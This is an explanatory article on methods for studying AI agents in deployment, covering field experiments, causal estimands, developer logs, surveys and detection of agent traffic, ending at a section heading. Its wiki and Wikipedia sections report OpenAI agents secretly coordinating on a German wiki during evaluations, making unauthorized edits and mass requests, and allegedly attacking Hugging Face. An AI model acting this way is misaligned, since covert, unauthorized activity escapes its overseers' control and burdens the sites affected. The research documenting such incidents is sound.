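# Studying AI agents in deployment: field observation, field experiments and separating an agent's effect from its surroundings

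## What studying an AI agent in the field means

Studying AI agents in the field means observing and testing them where they do their ordinary work, such as answering customers, editing shared documents, buying things or dealing with other software. The methods come mostly from animal behaviour research, economics and social psychology. The wider subject is machine behaviour, the empirical study of AI systems as actors in an environment. It takes its name from *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), a review in *Nature*.

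People use the word "agent" sometimes for a language model and sometimes for a whole product, and the difference matters when explaining what an agent did. In an invented example, an online furniture shop uses a chat assistant to handle the few hundred complaints it receives each week about late sofas and missing screws. The shop rents a language model from an AI developer. A second company supplies the scaffold, the software around the model, which puts the customer's message and order record into the model's input, reads the output and carries out any tool requests it contains. The shop has written two pages of instructions for the assistant (stay polite, refund up to €60 without asking, pass legal threats to staff). It also keeps a memory of each customer's earlier chats and has connected tools for looking up orders, paying refunds and handing the chat to a human.

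The agent is all of that together. The shop is the operator, because it set the agent up and can instruct it. The setting is everything outside the agent that can shape its behaviour: the customers, the staff who take over chats from the agent, the courier's tracking system, the chat platform's rules, and the shopping assistants, also agents, that some customers send to complain for them.

If the shop lowers the refund limit to €20, it has a new agent built on the same model, and last month's records describe the old one. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that complex behaviours such as negotiation or deception rarely come from a model alone, but arise once it has memory, planning, tools and a situation to act in. The paper compares the model to a brain, which makes action possible without determining which action follows. The comparison is loose, but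 a finding about the shop's agent still can't be assumed to hold for the model inside it, or the other way round.

### What a benchmark leaves open

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Suppose the shop's agent resolved 92% of the complaints in a benchmark of written cases with simulated customers. This result usefully shows that the agent can read an order record and apply a refund policy. But the benchmark doesn't test what happens when a customer posts online that the word "lawyer" gets a quicker answer, when the courier's system returns yesterday's status, or when busy staff start sending awkward chats back to the agent. The first and third of these situations arise only because the agent is in use at the shop.

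David Parkes, a Harvard computer scientist who co-wrote the 2019 review, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that systems from the lab may behave very differently once their behaviour depends on how people use them, including in ways the designers never intended. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive tweets after trolls taught it to. In Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, Rahwan points out that builders may concentrate on short timescales, and that behaviour over longer ones becomes visible only after deployment. In his hypothetical case, self-driving cars have eliminated some 90% of fatal accidents, but among the deaths that remain, one carmaker's cars kill far fewer passengers and twice as many pedestrians. Each car could still meet its performance benchmarks, and the pattern would appear only in counts of passenger and pedestrian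 deaths for each make.

Benchmarks are still useful. If the shop only wants to know whether a new model can read order records, a test set is cheaper than a month of live chats and gives a clearer answer.

### Machine behaviour and Tinbergen's questions

Rahwan and colleagues give three reasons for treating AI systems as actors to observe. First, algorithms are widely used, including in news ranking, credit, pricing, trading, policing and dating. Second, they are opaque. A short piece of code can specify how to train a system that even its makers struggle to interpret, companies keep much of the code and data secret, and even full access may not allow good predictions of how the system will behave in a changing environment. Third, because these systems are both common and opaque, their effects on people are hard to foresee.

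The second reason is the more important one. If people could derive an algorithm's behaviour from its design, they could respond to the spread of algorithms by reading designs more carefully, and wouldn't need a new field. Rahwan made a similar distinction when Quanta Magazine asked him whether a washing machine has behaviour. He said it does, but that the behaviour is uninteresting because engineers can predict nearly all its functions and malfunctions. A program doesn't have to be intelligent to be worth studying. A crude one that only reposts messages is a better subject than a washing machine, because the consequences depend on whom it interacts with.

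The review also sorts studies by scale. At the individual scale, a researcher can follow one machine through different conditions (the shop's agent with calm customers and with angry ones) or put several machines in the same condition (two vendors' agents with the same complaints). The collective scale covers interactions between machines. The review's examples include bots that edit Wikipedia, and trading programs that react to one another faster than any human trader can and have produced flash crashes. In the shop, an example would be a customer's assistant negotiating a refund with the shop's agent while no person reads the messages. The third scale covers interactions between humans and machines. Staff who now see only the hard complaints may become better at handling them, or quit. Customers change how they complain, and the shop reads the ratings and edits the agent's instructions.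 Rahwan and colleagues count such mixed systems among the hardest to study and the most important. They ask for long-run work in natural settings because the experiments they could cite on cooperation between people and bots came from laboratories.

The organising scheme comes from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. In 1963 he separated four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves and how it evolved. A full explanation of a bird's song, for example, includes both what the bird learned and the history of its species.

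The shop's agent, for example, habitually offers a refund in its first reply. Mechanism is what triggers the offer now. It might be an angry word in the message, a "late" flag in the order record or a line in the instructions, and a researcher can vary each and watch the result. Development is how this agent acquired the habit. Perhaps the developer trained the model on the judgements of people who liked quick concessions, or perhaps the shop added a sentence to the instructions in April after some bad reviews. Function is what the habit does now that keeps it in place. Early refunds may raise the satisfaction ratings, which the shop's manager reads every Monday, while the manager reads the refund ledger only once a quarter. Evolution is how the habit spread and what it carried over from earlier uses. The scaffold company may have written its standard instructions for a seller of phone cases,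 for whom a refund costs less than a long exchange with a customer, and every later client may have copied them.

All four answers can be true at once, and they suggest different remedies and require different records. The records for the function question are probably the hardest to obtain, because they belong to the operator. In 2019 Rahwan and colleagues judged that computer scientists had made substantial progress on mechanism and development but had paid less attention to function and evolution.

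Machines inherit changes differently from animals, and this affects how many independent agents a study can count. Most animals inherit from two parents in one event, whereas a software update can, in the review's example, copy a single change to millions of cars at once. If the developer replaces its model overnight, every shop that rents the model has a changed agent the next day. A hundred shops with the same model are therefore closer to one animal observed in a hundred places than to a hundred independent animals.

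### The objection from design

The shop's agent, unlike a blackbird, has a designer. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made the general point before the review appeared, writing that artefacts are not animals, even if they now share with us the language and reason that we thought set us apart (Bryson, 2015). Holme (2021), in *Minds, Machines and Herbert Simon*, thinks the review, which opens with a quotation from Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, misreads that book's title. By "artificial" Simon meant anything that people design and make. Such things are as they are because someone fitted them to a purpose in an environment, so researchers should study them as designed.

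Holme adds that it is easy to map one system onto another, but a biological analogy is useful only if it lets researchers apply results or methods from biology. If no part of ecology applies to a population of social media bots, calling it an "ecosystem" is no more informative than calling it a "botsystem".

Quanta Magazine raised a version of the objection with Rahwan, asking whether engineers define the behaviour in advance. He answered that they build the "brain" and the "limbs" and test them against a chosen metric, but what the machine goes on to do remains open-ended. In CNRS News' *Is a Robot just another "Animal"?* (2019), Jean-François Bonnefon, who co-wrote the review with Rahwan, argues that because people cannot access the rules inside these systems, they need a science of the systems' behaviour like the one they built for animals.

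A further and perhaps better reply is that an agent like the shop's has at least three designers, and none of them has seen the whole design. The developer does not know the refund limit, the shop has no access to the training data, and the scaffold company may know neither. Simon's own view also supports field study more than Holme allows. If artefacts take their shape from the environment they serve, that is a reason to study them there.

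Still, Holme's test is a good one, and some of the borrowed ideas pass it more easily than others. The ethogram, a fixed list of defined behaviours that observers use to code what they see, passes easily. So do Tinbergen's questions, as long as someone collects the records needed to answer them. Applying ideas about species and survival to chatbots has so far been less useful. Rahwan and colleagues warn against treating machines as people or animals, and they concede that scientists can take AI systems apart and modify them far more easily than living things. Field researchers ought to use this advantage. With the shop's permission, they can read the agent's instructions, delete one sentence and run last week's complaint again. Holme remains undecided, but suggests that a design-centred programme is the safer course, or at least a good complement.

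A separate objection, which Rahwan attributed to Bryson in comments to Quanta Magazine, is that giving machines agency takes responsibility away from people who may be misbehaving. The review answers that an owner is responsible when their dog bites someone, but studying how dogs behave is still useful. That seems right, though several parties could count as the owner of the shop's agent.

Other critics wanted more social science in the programme. In *The birth of machinology* (2019), the sociologist Mark Carrigan objects that the review centres on randomised experiments, statistical inference from observation and descriptive statistics, which leaves no room for interpreting agents and people's responses to them. He adds that the review seems to treat research on human-computer interaction as a separate endeavour. (The review does list that field among those raising the alarm, but makes little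 use of its methods.) A year later, Lindgren and Holmström's *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* took up the review's complaint that AI's makers do most of the studying, and went further. It argues that because people build their intentions and values into AI, researchers must study it within its society, using ethnographic and interpretive methods alongside computational ones. There is little reason to resist this. If a customer repeatedly types "human please", a log will record the messages, but researchers may have to ask the customer why.

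### The agent in its setting as the unit

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, apply the argument to language-model agents. They write that evaluation has traditionally taken the model as its unit, and that for agents the unit should be the agent in its environment. Their main reason is equifinality, which means that different processes can lead to the same outcome. If one negotiator wins a client a discount by finding shared values and another wins the same discount by making threats, a record of discounts won't show the difference.

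One of their scenarios, which is constructed rather than taken from a deployment, resembles the furniture shop. Two agents must each settle a complaint within five minutes, and they succeed if the customer then gives a "satisfied" rating. Agent A asks questions, acknowledges the frustration and works towards a solution. Agent B immediately offers compensation, such as a full refund. Both succeed, but B may be teaching customers that complaining earns compensation, an effect the shop would see only later and in other records.

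According to Cherep and colleagues, a measure such as the rating does not identify a property such as the agent's strategy if two agents can score the same on the measure but differ in the property. A behavioural test adds a second measure, which the researcher computes from the agent's sequence of actions and which must differ whenever the property differs. For the complaint agents, Cherep and colleagues suggest counting conversation turns with a simulated customer as the complaint gets harder. An agent whose count never changes is probably following a script.

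Under this definition, agents that differ in strategy must get different results on a valid test, but agents with the same strategy may also get different results, for example because one is wordier. An equal result is therefore strong evidence that the strategies are the same, while a difference needs further investigation. Animal researchers have long dealt with this problem. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan held that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental faculty where a lower one explains the behaviour, and *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) similarly calls for experimenters studying AI to control for alternative explanations. Agent A might ask more questions on hard complaints because it is trying to find out what went wrong, or only because the customer's messages are longer.

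The scenarios don't show how often equal scores hide a difference that matters, but Cherep and colleagues collect some measured cases from robotics. In 2021, Seyde and colleagues restricted a controller to full power or none. It matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, although such jerky control can damage a physical machine. In 2023, Raffin and colleagues compared learned walking policies with a simple oscillator that uses no sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks, and it kept working when the sensors became noisy, while the learned policies got sharply worse. Earlier work by Cherep and other colleagues provides evidence about settings. They intercepted web pages on their way to shopping agents and altered prices, ratings and nudges. The agents reacted to all three far more strongly than human shoppers did.

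Cherep and colleagues do not want to replace performance tests, which they regard as effective wherever the measure identifies the property of interest.

### With the agent and without it

Records of what the agent did are one thing, and the difference it made is another. Statisticians define that difference through potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman introduced for farm trials in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended in the 1970s to studies without random assignment. Each unit, here one complaint, has an outcome that would follow if the agent handled it and an outcome that would follow if the agent did not. The effect is the gap between them:

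effect for complaint *i* = outcome of *i* with the agent − outcome of *i* without the agent

Each complaint is handled by either the agent or staff, so researchers can observe only one of the two possible outcomes. If the agent answers a chat and the customer complains again nine days later, nobody can find out what that customer would have done after a chat with staff. Researchers therefore estimate averages over many complaints. They also have to assume that the outcome of one complaint does not depend on who handled the others. When it does, this is called interference.

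"Without the agent" could mean that a staff member handles the complaint in the same minute, that a staff member handles it the next morning, or that the customer uses the old menu of buttons. The agent may do better than one of these and worse than another. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, including the comparison. For the shop, it might be the difference between the share of all chat complaints in March that would be resolved if the agent handled them and the share that would be resolved if staff handled them immediately.

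A confounder is a factor that influences both which agent is present and the outcome, which distorts the comparison. In the invented figures below, the shop sends most easy complaints to the agent and most hard ones to staff.

| Resolved complaints (invented) | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 680 of 800 (85%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |
| Staff | 180 of 200 (90%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) |

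Overall the agent looks 18 percentage points better than staff, but it is 5 points worse on easy complaints and 10 points worse on hard ones. Difficulty is the confounder, since it affects both who gets the complaint and whether anyone resolves it. If difficulty is the only confounder, the agent's average effect over all 2,000 complaints is −7.5 points.

That is only one of three estimands. Over the complaints the agent handles now, which are mostly easy, its effect is −6 points. Over the complaints that staff handle now, it is −9 points, which is the figure the shop needs if it is considering letting the staff go. None of the three figures holds if another factor also affects who handles a chat, for instance if the agent gets every chat that arrives at night. Random assignment prevents bias from unrecorded factors too, because a coin toss is unrelated to them.

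Experiments of this kind can sit at various distances from ordinary life. The economists Glenn Harrison and John List, in *Field Experiments* (2004), classified them by who the subjects are, what information they bring, and how true to life the goods, the task, the stakes and the environment are. A conventional laboratory experiment uses students, an abstract task and imposed rules. An artefactual field experiment keeps the abstract task but recruits people from the field, such as the shop's real customers. In a framed field experiment the task, the goods or the information also come from the field, so those customers would bring complaints about real furniture to a test session, knowing that it is one. A natural field experiment takes place where people do the activity anyway, and they do not know that they are in an experiment. The shop would run one by assigning live chats at random to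 the agent or to staff. (A natural experiment is something else, a change that the researcher did not make.)

Harrison and List had human subjects in mind, but a study of an AI agent has to place both the people and the agent on the scale from laboratory to field. If real customers chat with a copy of the agent that lacks its memory or refund tool, the customers are in the field but the agent is still in the laboratory. Researchers also have less control in the field, because they can't replay a real customer's complaint as they can a simulated one. The experiment can also harm that customer, which is why Rahwan and colleagues ask for careful ethical oversight of interventions in real settings.

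Which study to run depends on the question. The question in the last row of the table needs the most data, because the difference between two agents can change from one setting to another. This change is called an interaction effect, and when it is large, researchers can't assign a single share of the outcome to the agent.

| Kind of question | For the shop's agent | What to compare | Kind of study |
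|---|---|---|---|
| Description | How often does it offer a refund in its first reply? | Nothing, or one period with another | Observation and coding of records |
| Effect of deployment | Does it resolve more complaints than staff would? | Similar complaints with and without the agent | Natural field experiment, or a natural experiment where nobody can randomise |
| Effect on a group | Do staff teams work differently once they have it? | Whole teams with and without the agent | Experiment that assigns groups |
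| Share due to agent or setting | Do early refunds follow the agent or the shop? | Several agents, each in several shops | Crossed design |

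## Getting records of what agents do

Every kind of study in that table starts from traces, the records an agent leaves behind, such as logs, transcripts, posts and edits. Nobody holds a complete set. The furniture shop has records of its agent's chats and refunds, the model's developer has the text that passed through the model, and the courier's server has a log line for each parcel the agent looked up. An outside researcher may have only what appears in public.

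| Source | Who can get it | What it shows | What it leaves out | Which agents it over-represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' and operators' logs | The company, and outsiders it invites | Prompts, tool calls, sometimes whole sessions | What happened later, outside the product | Busy agents on one company's models, especially coding agents |
| Surveys and interviews | Anyone the builders will talk to | The builders' reasons and the limits they set | What the agent actually did | Agents that reached users, built by teams in the researchers' networks |
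| Public traces | Anyone | The exact words and times of posts and edits | Reading, reasoning, deleted pages | Agents that write a lot under recognisable names |
| Records of visited sites | The site's owner | Every request, including those that only read a page | The agent's instructions and purpose | Agents that send heavy traffic or declare themselves |

### Developers' logs

Some of the largest published studies of agents in use come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because it holds the records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of these records. The first is from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where its researchers can follow a session from start to finish. The second is from the API, the connection through which thousands of customers' own software sends requests to Claude. The researchers can't follow whole sessions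 there, so they analysed nearly a million tool calls individually. A tool call is a single request by the model to do something, such as run a command.

The researchers could not read the conversations and instead used a tool now named Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the tool. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the tool groups the answers into categories. The researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. This protects users' privacy, but a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category without anyone noticing. The tool also drops categories that contain too few customers, so it can miss rare behaviour.

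In Claude Code, a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the rise continued smoothly across model releases, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. The smooth rise is suggestive, but it would also have appeared if users took up each new model gradually.

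The company warns that its user base was growing quickly. New users give the agent less freedom, so their arrival may have held the median down while existing users were delegating more. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly in part because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. We can't tell from either figure what happened to any fixed group of people without adjusting for the changing mix of users and tasks.

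By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but the data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day or more, and these users may have been unusually willing to trust the agent from the start.

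The API figures are harder to interpret. Claude classified 73% of tool calls as having some human involvement. Manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share may be lower. But a customer's staff may also review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, and it suspects that several of the riskiest-looking groups of actions were security tests.

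Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but the share of agents that write software may be different, because tasks that take more calls count for more in the sample. If repairing a program takes 200 tool calls and issuing a refund takes four (invented figures), one repair counts as much as fifty refunds.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). The agent took about ten actions per prompt on average, and occasionally more than a hundred.

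Because a model produced these labels, the researchers compared some of them with telemetry, the data that the product records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude had labelled as creating or changing code contained code changes. This is good evidence for that label, but telemetry can't show whose idea a change was. The study also excludes non-interactive use, such as runs that a script starts, although Anthropic calls it a substantial share of activity. This exclusion is probably the most serious gap for anyone who wants to know how much agents do on their own.

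### Asking the people who build agents

Researchers can rarely tell from logs why someone limited an agent to ten steps, but they can ask practitioners. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results use only the 86 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot.

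These systems seem less autonomous than the ones in Anthropic's logs. About 68% run for at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate them. Finance, technology and corporate services each came up in over 40% of answers (respondents could name several fields), whereas no field outside software made up more than a few percent of calls on Anthropic's API.

Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. In the survey, a system with 300 users counts as much as one with a million, while in the logs the busiest agents dominate. The survey's ten steps are how far builders said a system runs before a person steps in. Claude Code's ten actions per prompt are an average of what the agent actually did, and some prompts lead to many more. The resemblance between the two numbers is a coincidence. The studies also cover different populations. Claude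 Code is one product, used mostly for programming, while the deployed systems in the survey come from 26 fields, including retail and healthcare. One team interviewed had an agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, and another had one that helps sales staff with customers.

Recruitment also affected the sample. The interviewers began with teams in their own professional network and worked outwards, and teams could accept only if company policy allowed it. The survey went out through a Berkeley summit, an online course, a meetup and social media. Restricting the results to deployed systems also excludes agents that never reached users. Pan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations and advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

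The study is more useful for learning why teams set up their agents as they do. For example, some teams keep old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade can break an agent built around the old model's behavior. A researcher counting tool calls could see that both models were in use but would have to guess the reason.

### What outsiders can find

Coding agents leave traces in public repositories on sites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Anthropic reports that coding agents are now active in over twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as in late 2025. Counts like this miss agents' work that programmers submit under their own names.

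Wikis are a good source of records because they usually keep old versions of each page, with the time and author of every edit. Researchers told Reuters that they found DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, in late August 2026 while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the largely dormant site over about two months. The agents used it as a message board about tasks OpenAI was evaluating them on.

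The researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale collective, attributed the edits to OpenAI for several reasons. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as OpenAIResearcher, though anyone could have chosen such a name. Nearly all the edits came from network addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies rent. The activity also stopped abruptly after visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the pages and shut the agents down. Each piece of evidence has other possible explanations, but an impostor would have struggled to produce all of it. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had written to several internet sites, in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints in full.

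The researchers could see what the agents wrote on the wiki, but not the reasoning the models generated before writing. They also couldn't tell whether the tasks were part of training or a test. Some deleted pages are permanently lost because the wiki doesn't save very short edits. Anyone who wants to explain why the agents behaved as they did would need OpenAI's records.

Others then used the published data to look for more agent activity. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases. He and other volunteers have linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds are a handful of posts, and much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation. The volunteers haven't traced most of the sites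 to any company.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes two of the finds: a high school teacher's chemistry wiki with close to 30 agent edits, and a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that recorded tens of thousands of requests for a single news page.

Searching by known names and phrases is quick, but it finds agents that resemble those already found and would miss one with an ordinary name and new wording. It would also match a prankster who copied a phrase from the published data, so a match from before publication is better evidence of an agent than a later one.

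### Records kept by the sites agents visit

Public pages mostly show agents that write, but a site's owner can also see agents that only read, because the server can log every request. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems after the incidents on other sites. Infobae's *Wikipedia señala a agentes de OpenAI de generar textos irregulares* (2026) cites a blog that counted 54 links in the foundation's list of edits, 46 of them to test pages. Wikimedia also found millions of automated requests that it attributes to OpenAI's agents, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). A study of the edit history alone would have missed nearly all of this activity.

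Some of Wikimedia's claims are better supported than others. Its logs can establish that programs sent the requests, but the foundation itself judged that OpenAI ran those programs. It also suggests that the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its query services in May 2026. Infobae, again citing the blog, notes that the separate technical report on the outage attributes it to "aggressive crawlers" without naming an operator. OpenAI is reviewing the activity with Wikimedia but has not independently verified any link to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. In Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, complains about the effort it took to investigate and attribute the activity, and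 a smaller site may be unable to do this at all.

### Recognising an agent

An agent is easiest to recognize when it declares itself. A program that requests a web page normally sends a short text, called a user agent, that identifies it. In slides on bot traffic, the Wikimedia Foundation lists its user-agent policy among the rules it wants visitors to follow. According to Help Net Security, Wikipedia also allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but nobody sought approval for the edits that Wikimedia attributes to OpenAI. An honest declaration identifies both the agent and its operator, but a dishonest operator can omit the declaration or copy someone else's.

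Network data is harder to fake, but an IP address in a rented cloud identifies a data centre rather than an operator. Timing can help, for instance when dozens of accounts start and stop together or post seconds apart all night. But an ordinary script with no language model can produce the same pattern, and an operator can avoid it by slowing an agent down.

With any of these signs, a researcher will miss some agents and take some people for agents. Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, 200 of which belong to agents, and a detector flags 80% of the agents and 2% of the people (all invented figures):

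flagged agents = 0.80 × 200 = 160

flagged people = 0.02 × 9,800 = 196

More than half of the 356 flagged accounts belong to people, even though the detector correctly classifies 98% of people. In addition, 40 agents are among the accounts the researcher treats as human. Any comparison between "agents" and "people" on this forum will therefore have some of each in both groups, which usually makes agents and people look more alike than they are.

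If the researcher has measured both error rates on accounts whose owners are known, it is possible to correct the total. With *A* for the true number of agents,

356 = 0.80 × *A* + 0.02 × (10,000 − *A*)

which gives *A* = 200. The correction doesn't reveal which accounts are the agents. And the missed agents are unlikely to be a random fifth. They are probably the ones that write most like people, so what holds for the agents the detector caught may not hold for them.

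Requiring two independent signs means fewer people are mistaken for agents, but more agents are missed. This is sensible before quoting a post as agent behaviour or asking a site to ban an account. Missed agents are a bigger problem when measuring human traffic, because they are counted as people. Tech Digest reports that AI bots disguised as people inflated Wikipedia's visitor numbers while human traffic fell by 8%.

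Knowing that an agent wrote a post doesn't establish whether the post was the agent's idea or a person's. Gizmodo reports that the owner of an agent that Wikipedia banned admitted he "might have suggested" it write about the experience. Many posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, raise the same doubt.

### Privacy and legal access

Records of what agents do nearly always contain information about people. The shop's chats include home addresses and occasionally more private details, such as a divorce given as the reason for returning a sofa. Public data needs care too. The Nightingale researchers published a copy of the agents' wiki pages after trying to remove personal information, and left out ordinary users' posts. Working from this copy is safer than visiting the wiki, which publicly logs visitors' network addresses. Those logs helped the researchers trace visits back to OpenAI,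 but they also expose anyone else who visits. In the EU, a username or network address can count as personal data even on a public page.

Redacting a record by deleting the human messages removes what the agent was responding to. Where the law and the site's rules allow, researchers can instead replace each person's name with a fixed code, which keeps the order of the conversation without showing who took part.

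Outside researchers can usually study a developer's logs only if the developer invites them. In the pilot described in *Enabling independent research*, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The groups received only aggregated data, but were free to publish findings inconvenient to the company. Every dataset needed a privacy review, so they couldn't repeatedly refine their questions on the real data. They tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of more casual conversations, and some that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations.

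OpenAI gave three outside researchers closer access after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. But OpenAI set the conditions, which allowed the researchers a few days on site and covered roughly one week of events. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups in this position have to stay on good terms with the company if they want to get access again.

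Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers legal rights to data from online platforms and search engines, but only those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. These services must let qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, use data that is already public. For non-public data, researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The Commission's detailed rules for these applications took effect on 29 October 2025. Both routes are limited to research on systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request for non-public data that would endanger its security or trade secrets.

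Wikipedia is a designated platform, so researchers could in principle use Article 40 to get its records of agent traffic. A small wiki is far below the threshold for designation. The article probably doesn't cover a coding agent's logs, since the product doesn't publish its users' material. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two for the most severe. According to Nolan, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the German wiki but would not say when the report arrived. Such reports go to the regulator, and the Act gives researchers no right to read them.

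## Telling an agent's behaviour from its operator's

Suppose a researcher has every post from one account, knows that a language model wrote them all, and finds one that announces a new religion for AI agents. The model may tend to write such things when nobody has given it a subject. Or the operator may have put "you are a prophet" in the standing instructions weeks earlier, or typed "announce a religion" a minute before the post appeared. The text could be the same in all three cases, so the researcher may not be able to tell from the posts which one happened.

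The agent includes both the model and its standing instructions, so in the first two cases the post is the agent's behaviour, even if the operator supplied the idea. In the third, a person outside the agent prompted the post. A researcher therefore has to ask both whether a person stepped in at the time and who wrote the instructions, and evidence on one question may not help answer the other.

### Moltbook and the heartbeat

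Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents there seemed to be claiming consciousness, writing manifestos against humanity and founding a religion called Crustafarianism. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues, in *Agents in the Wild*, describe the religion as a spontaneous development, but people could easily take part. According to the blog post *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, registering an account took a short web request and a tweet from the owner, and the site couldn't verify that the poster was an agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, adds that anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name, and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed.

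Many of these agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that keeps an agent's standing instructions in text files. One file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's persona, and another, AGENTS.md, contains its operating rules. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw inserts these files into the model's input on every turn.

OpenClaw also has a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent without any message from a person. The default interval is 30 minutes, according to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), but Moltbook's instruction file for visiting agents called for at least four hours between visits. When an agent wakes, it reads the forum and then posts, comments or does nothing. It can also reply immediately when another account mentions it.

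### Measuring the rhythm of posts

Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, and that a person who prompts it whenever they like would break the rhythm. To measure this, Li used the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

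Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an account that posts hourly with one that posts daily. In the invented cases below, both accounts post every four hours on average.

| Gaps between posts, in hours (invented) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 11, 0.5, 8 | 4.0 | 5.13 | 1.28 |

Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts from the forum's first fourteen days. Li left comments out of the timing measure because agents often write them in reaction to something. Li also dropped gaps of under a second, as probable duplicates, and accounts with fewer than five posts, which left 9,838 accounts. Li labelled the 15.3% of these scoring below 0.5 on the timing measure autonomous, the 54.8% scoring above 1.0 human-influenced, and the remaining 29.9% ambiguous.

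Li then searched by keyword for the earliest post on each of six themes that had gone viral, and looked up its author's class. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts. The first anti-human post came from an account in the middle range, at 0.88. For the other two themes, secret languages and agents' talk of "my human", Li could not classify the first author by timing. Li concludes that people were behind most of the viral stories, since none of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent.

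This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of the first authors had a timing class and only 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts were regular. Four accounts drawn at random would include no regular ones about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

Li also compared how common each theme was before and after a shutdown of the site at the end of January. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, which Li took as a sign that it had depended on human effort. But a steep fall isn't a reliable sign of human prompting. The "my human" posts fell almost fourfold, more than posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency, and Li attributes the "my human" posts to Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested the subject.

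### Other causes of irregular timing

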